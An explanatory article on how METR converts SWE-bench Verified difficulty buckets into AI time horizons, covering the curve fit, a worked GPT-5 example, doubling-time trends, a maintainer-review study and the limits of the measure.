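The benchmark can no longer separate the best models. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 differ by ten tasks, far fewer than the number OpenAI considers faulty. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", and Vals AI has archived its results and stopped testing new models on it.

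## How METR turned the buckets into AI time horizons

Anthropic used the longest tasks as a pass mark, but METR wanted a figure it could plot over time, so it combined each model's scores across the buckets into a 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks, nearly all from its own test suites. It then applied the method to SWE-bench Verified to see whether the same trend appeared on tasks it hadn't built.

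A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements. A model's chance of solving a particular task at its horizon can also be well above or below 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. Among those that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

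### From buckets to a curve

The method needs a human time for each task, but OpenAI's labels give only ranges. METR replaced each range with the geometric mean of its limits, which is the square root of their product. Limits of 15 and 60 minutes give 30 minutes, and 60 and 240 give 120. The longest bucket has no upper limit, so METR chose 16 hours, which gives 480 minutes. This choice hardly affects the results because the bucket contains only three tasks. The easiest bucket's lower limit of one minute, which gives a mean of 3.9 minutes, affects them much more.

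METR then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates h and β. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope, β, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

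METR also reduced the influence of projects with many tasks, because tasks from the same project tend to be similar. It divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks from its project, so a project with 100 tasks counts ten times as much as a project with one.

### A worked example

GPT-5's scores from Vals AI can illustrate the method, although the result is not METR's. The example uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, because the curve becomes a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of task length. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% success rate.

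| Difficulty bucket | Assigned time | GPT-5 resolve rate | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 84% | 1.66 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | 65% | 0.62 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 26% | −1.05 |

Between 30 and 120 minutes, task length doubles twice and the log-odds fall by 1.67, or about 0.83 per doubling. The log-odds are 0.62 at 30 minutes, so they reach zero after 0.74 of a doubling. The horizon is therefore 30 × 2^0.74, or about 50 minutes.

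A line through the two easiest buckets gives a different horizon, about 102 minutes. Task length doubles 2.95 times between 3.9 and 30 minutes, while the log-odds fall by only 1.04, or 0.35 per doubling. At that rate, the log-odds reach zero after another 1.76 doublings.

The same model on the same benchmark thus has a horizon of 50 or 102 minutes, depending on which buckets set the slope. Fitting all 500 tasks with equal weight gives about 63 minutes, but that fit predicts that GPT-5 would solve 17 of the 42 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour bucket, and it solved 11. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 50 and 102 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 11 out of 42 runs from about 15% to 41%, which would move the 50-minute estimate only to between 43 and 72 minutes.

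The three points don't lie on one line, possibly because 3.9 minutes is too short an estimate for the typical task in the easiest bucket. An estimate of about 13 minutes would put them on one line. Alternatively, faulty tests may keep scores on easy tasks well below 100%, which would flatten the top of the curve. Either way, a horizon calculated from these buckets is accurate to within a factor of about two at best.

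### A doubling time of 70 days

In its 2025 analysis, METR used task-by-task results from the SWE-bench project's public collection to calculate time horizons for six models, then compared these with the horizons on its own tasks.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.56 minutes | 1.18 minutes | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 minutes | 0.83 minutes | 7.8 |
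| GPT-4o | 9.17 minutes | 5.96 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.22 minutes | 5.91 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 28.98 minutes | 16.88 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.21 minutes | 51.21 minutes | 0.8 |

The horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the horizons of the 2024 models doubled every 143 days. Both trends look exponential, which METR counted as support for its main finding, but the SWE-bench Verified trend is about twice as fast.

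METR thinks the labels underestimate how long the easiest tasks take, as its seven timed attempts suggested. A weak model solves few tasks outside the easiest bucket, so its horizon depends heavily on the 3.9 minutes assigned to that bucket. If those tasks take longer, the weak model's estimated horizon is too short. A stronger model's horizon falls between 30 and 120 minutes, where the error has less effect. The error would therefore make the trend from early to later models too steep. The table fits this explanation, since the horizons from the two task sets differ by a factor of seven or more for the two oldest models and by much less for o1.

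Two of the horizons are also shorter than any time METR assigned to a task. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is 0.83 minutes (50 seconds), while the shortest assigned time is nearly four minutes. METR could get horizons this short only by extending the curve beyond its data.

The harnesses, the software around the models, may have contributed too. GPT-4 1106 and GPT-4o have almost the same time horizon on METR's tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified GPT-4o's is five times as long. Some of that difference may come from the harness, since GPT-4o's score had differed by ten points between two harnesses.

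The 70-day trend didn't last. If it had, the time horizon would have grown from o1's 51 minutes in December 2024 to about 16 hours by September 2025. When METR repeated the calculation in 2026, it got about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The later calculation used different test runs and didn't weight tasks by project, but those changes probably don't explain a twentyfold shortfall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved only 31% of the tasks in the 1-to-4-hour bucket in Vals AI's tests, which rules out a horizon near 16 hours.

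### Why better minutes are hard to supply

A sensible correction to the 3.9 minutes assigned to the easiest tasks has to change the next bucket's time too, but nobody has timed any tasks in that bucket. METR's contractors averaged 32.9 minutes on four of the easiest tasks. If that figure replaced 3.9 minutes and nothing else changed, the easiest tasks would count as longer than those in the next bucket, which is set at 30 minutes. GPT-5's success rate would then appear to rise from 65% to 84% as tasks got slightly longer.

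The choice makes a large difference. The table below compares GPT-5 with a weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, which solved 46% of the tasks in the easiest bucket and 28% in the next in Vals AI's tests. Each line runs through only those two buckets, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption about human times | Times for the two buckets | GPT OSS 120B horizon | GPT-5 horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
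| METR's conversion | 3.9 and 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 102 minutes | 40 |
| Lower limit of 5 minutes instead of 1 | 8.7 and 30 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 63 minutes | 9 |
| Half an hour of start-up time added to every task | 34 and 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 84 minutes | 3 |

The models' scores are the same in every row, but the gap between the models shrinks from fortyfold to threefold only because the assumptions about people change. If one model were old and the other new, the first row would show more than five doublings and the last about one and a half.

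The half-hour of start-up time is only a guess, although it puts the easiest bucket close to METR's measured average. Whether to add it depends on whose time the horizon is meant to represent. METR describes its own tasks in terms of someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire, while OpenAI's labels are estimates for someone who has some familiarity with the code. So the minutes in METR's comparison of the two task sets don't mean quite the same thing.

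Errors like this affect METR's main trend much less. In a later METR note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors points out that the tasks behind that trend span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows or shrinks with task length would barely change the doubling time. All but three SWE-bench Verified tasks fall between 3.9 and 120 minutes, a factor of 31, so an eightfold error at one end covers more than half of that range on a logarithmic scale.

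*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the main trend by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation on METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger workers, which would bias the doubling time.

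### When maintainers judge the patches

The results so far count a task as solved if the patch passes the tests. In a March 2026 study with four project maintainers, METR used a stricter standard and counted a patch only if the maintainers would accept it. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, without being told which patches came from an AI. METR sent them only patches that had passed the tests and counted those that failed as rejected.

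Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by this figure, so that a model whose fixes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

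The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which unit tests largely miss.

METR then fitted the time horizon curve twice for each model, using OpenAI's labels both times.

| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
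| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR considers the drop in level its most robust finding from this part of the study, though the sizes of the drops are less certain. The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so reaching 50% often means extending the curve beyond the data. The maintainers' horizons also fall at the short end of the scale, where the assigned minutes are least reliable. If the easiest tasks take longer than 3.9 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8-minute horizon is probably too short and the sixfold drop too large.

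In describing these fits, METR doesn't mention the adjustment for the maintainers' strictness. If METR left it out, some of the drop would come from using a 50% threshold when the maintainers approved only 68% of human fixes that had already been accepted.

METR also doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The 8-minute figure therefore applies to unrevised first drafts, and an engineer who reviews the output and sends it back may get useful work on longer tasks.

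The study can't show whether acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling times ran from −158 months to 2 months, a range METR itself found hard to take seriously.

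### When scores stop falling with length

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, set a minimum for the strength of that relationship and extended the method to other kinds of work. It estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, while the horizon for self-driving took about 20 months to double.

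METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it had a slope, β, below 0.25. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. On the remaining benchmarks, METR left out individual models with slopes below 0.25. Some video benchmarks showed almost no link between a video's length and a model's success. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the link between task length and success was clear for weaker models but faded as scores approached the maximum.

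The same thing has happened on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's slope in the worked example is about 0.45, well above the limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved 97% of the easiest bucket, 95% of the next and all 45 longer tasks, so its results are too uniform to give a meaningful slope. Vals AI's rounded percentages are consistent with either five or six failures in the easiest bucket. With five, an unweighted fit gives a slope of about 0.05 and a time horizon longer than the age of the universe, while with six the slope changes sign and the model appears to do better as tasks get longer.

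### Horizons on harder tasks

METR also began to run out of tasks long enough to measure new models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were that long, and many of the longest had estimated rather than measured human times. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

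METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its updated results for public models. The models were still improving exponentially on tasks with automatically checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). SWE-bench Verified can't track this progress because almost none of its tasks are long enough.

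METR also tested work that is harder to grade automatically. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.
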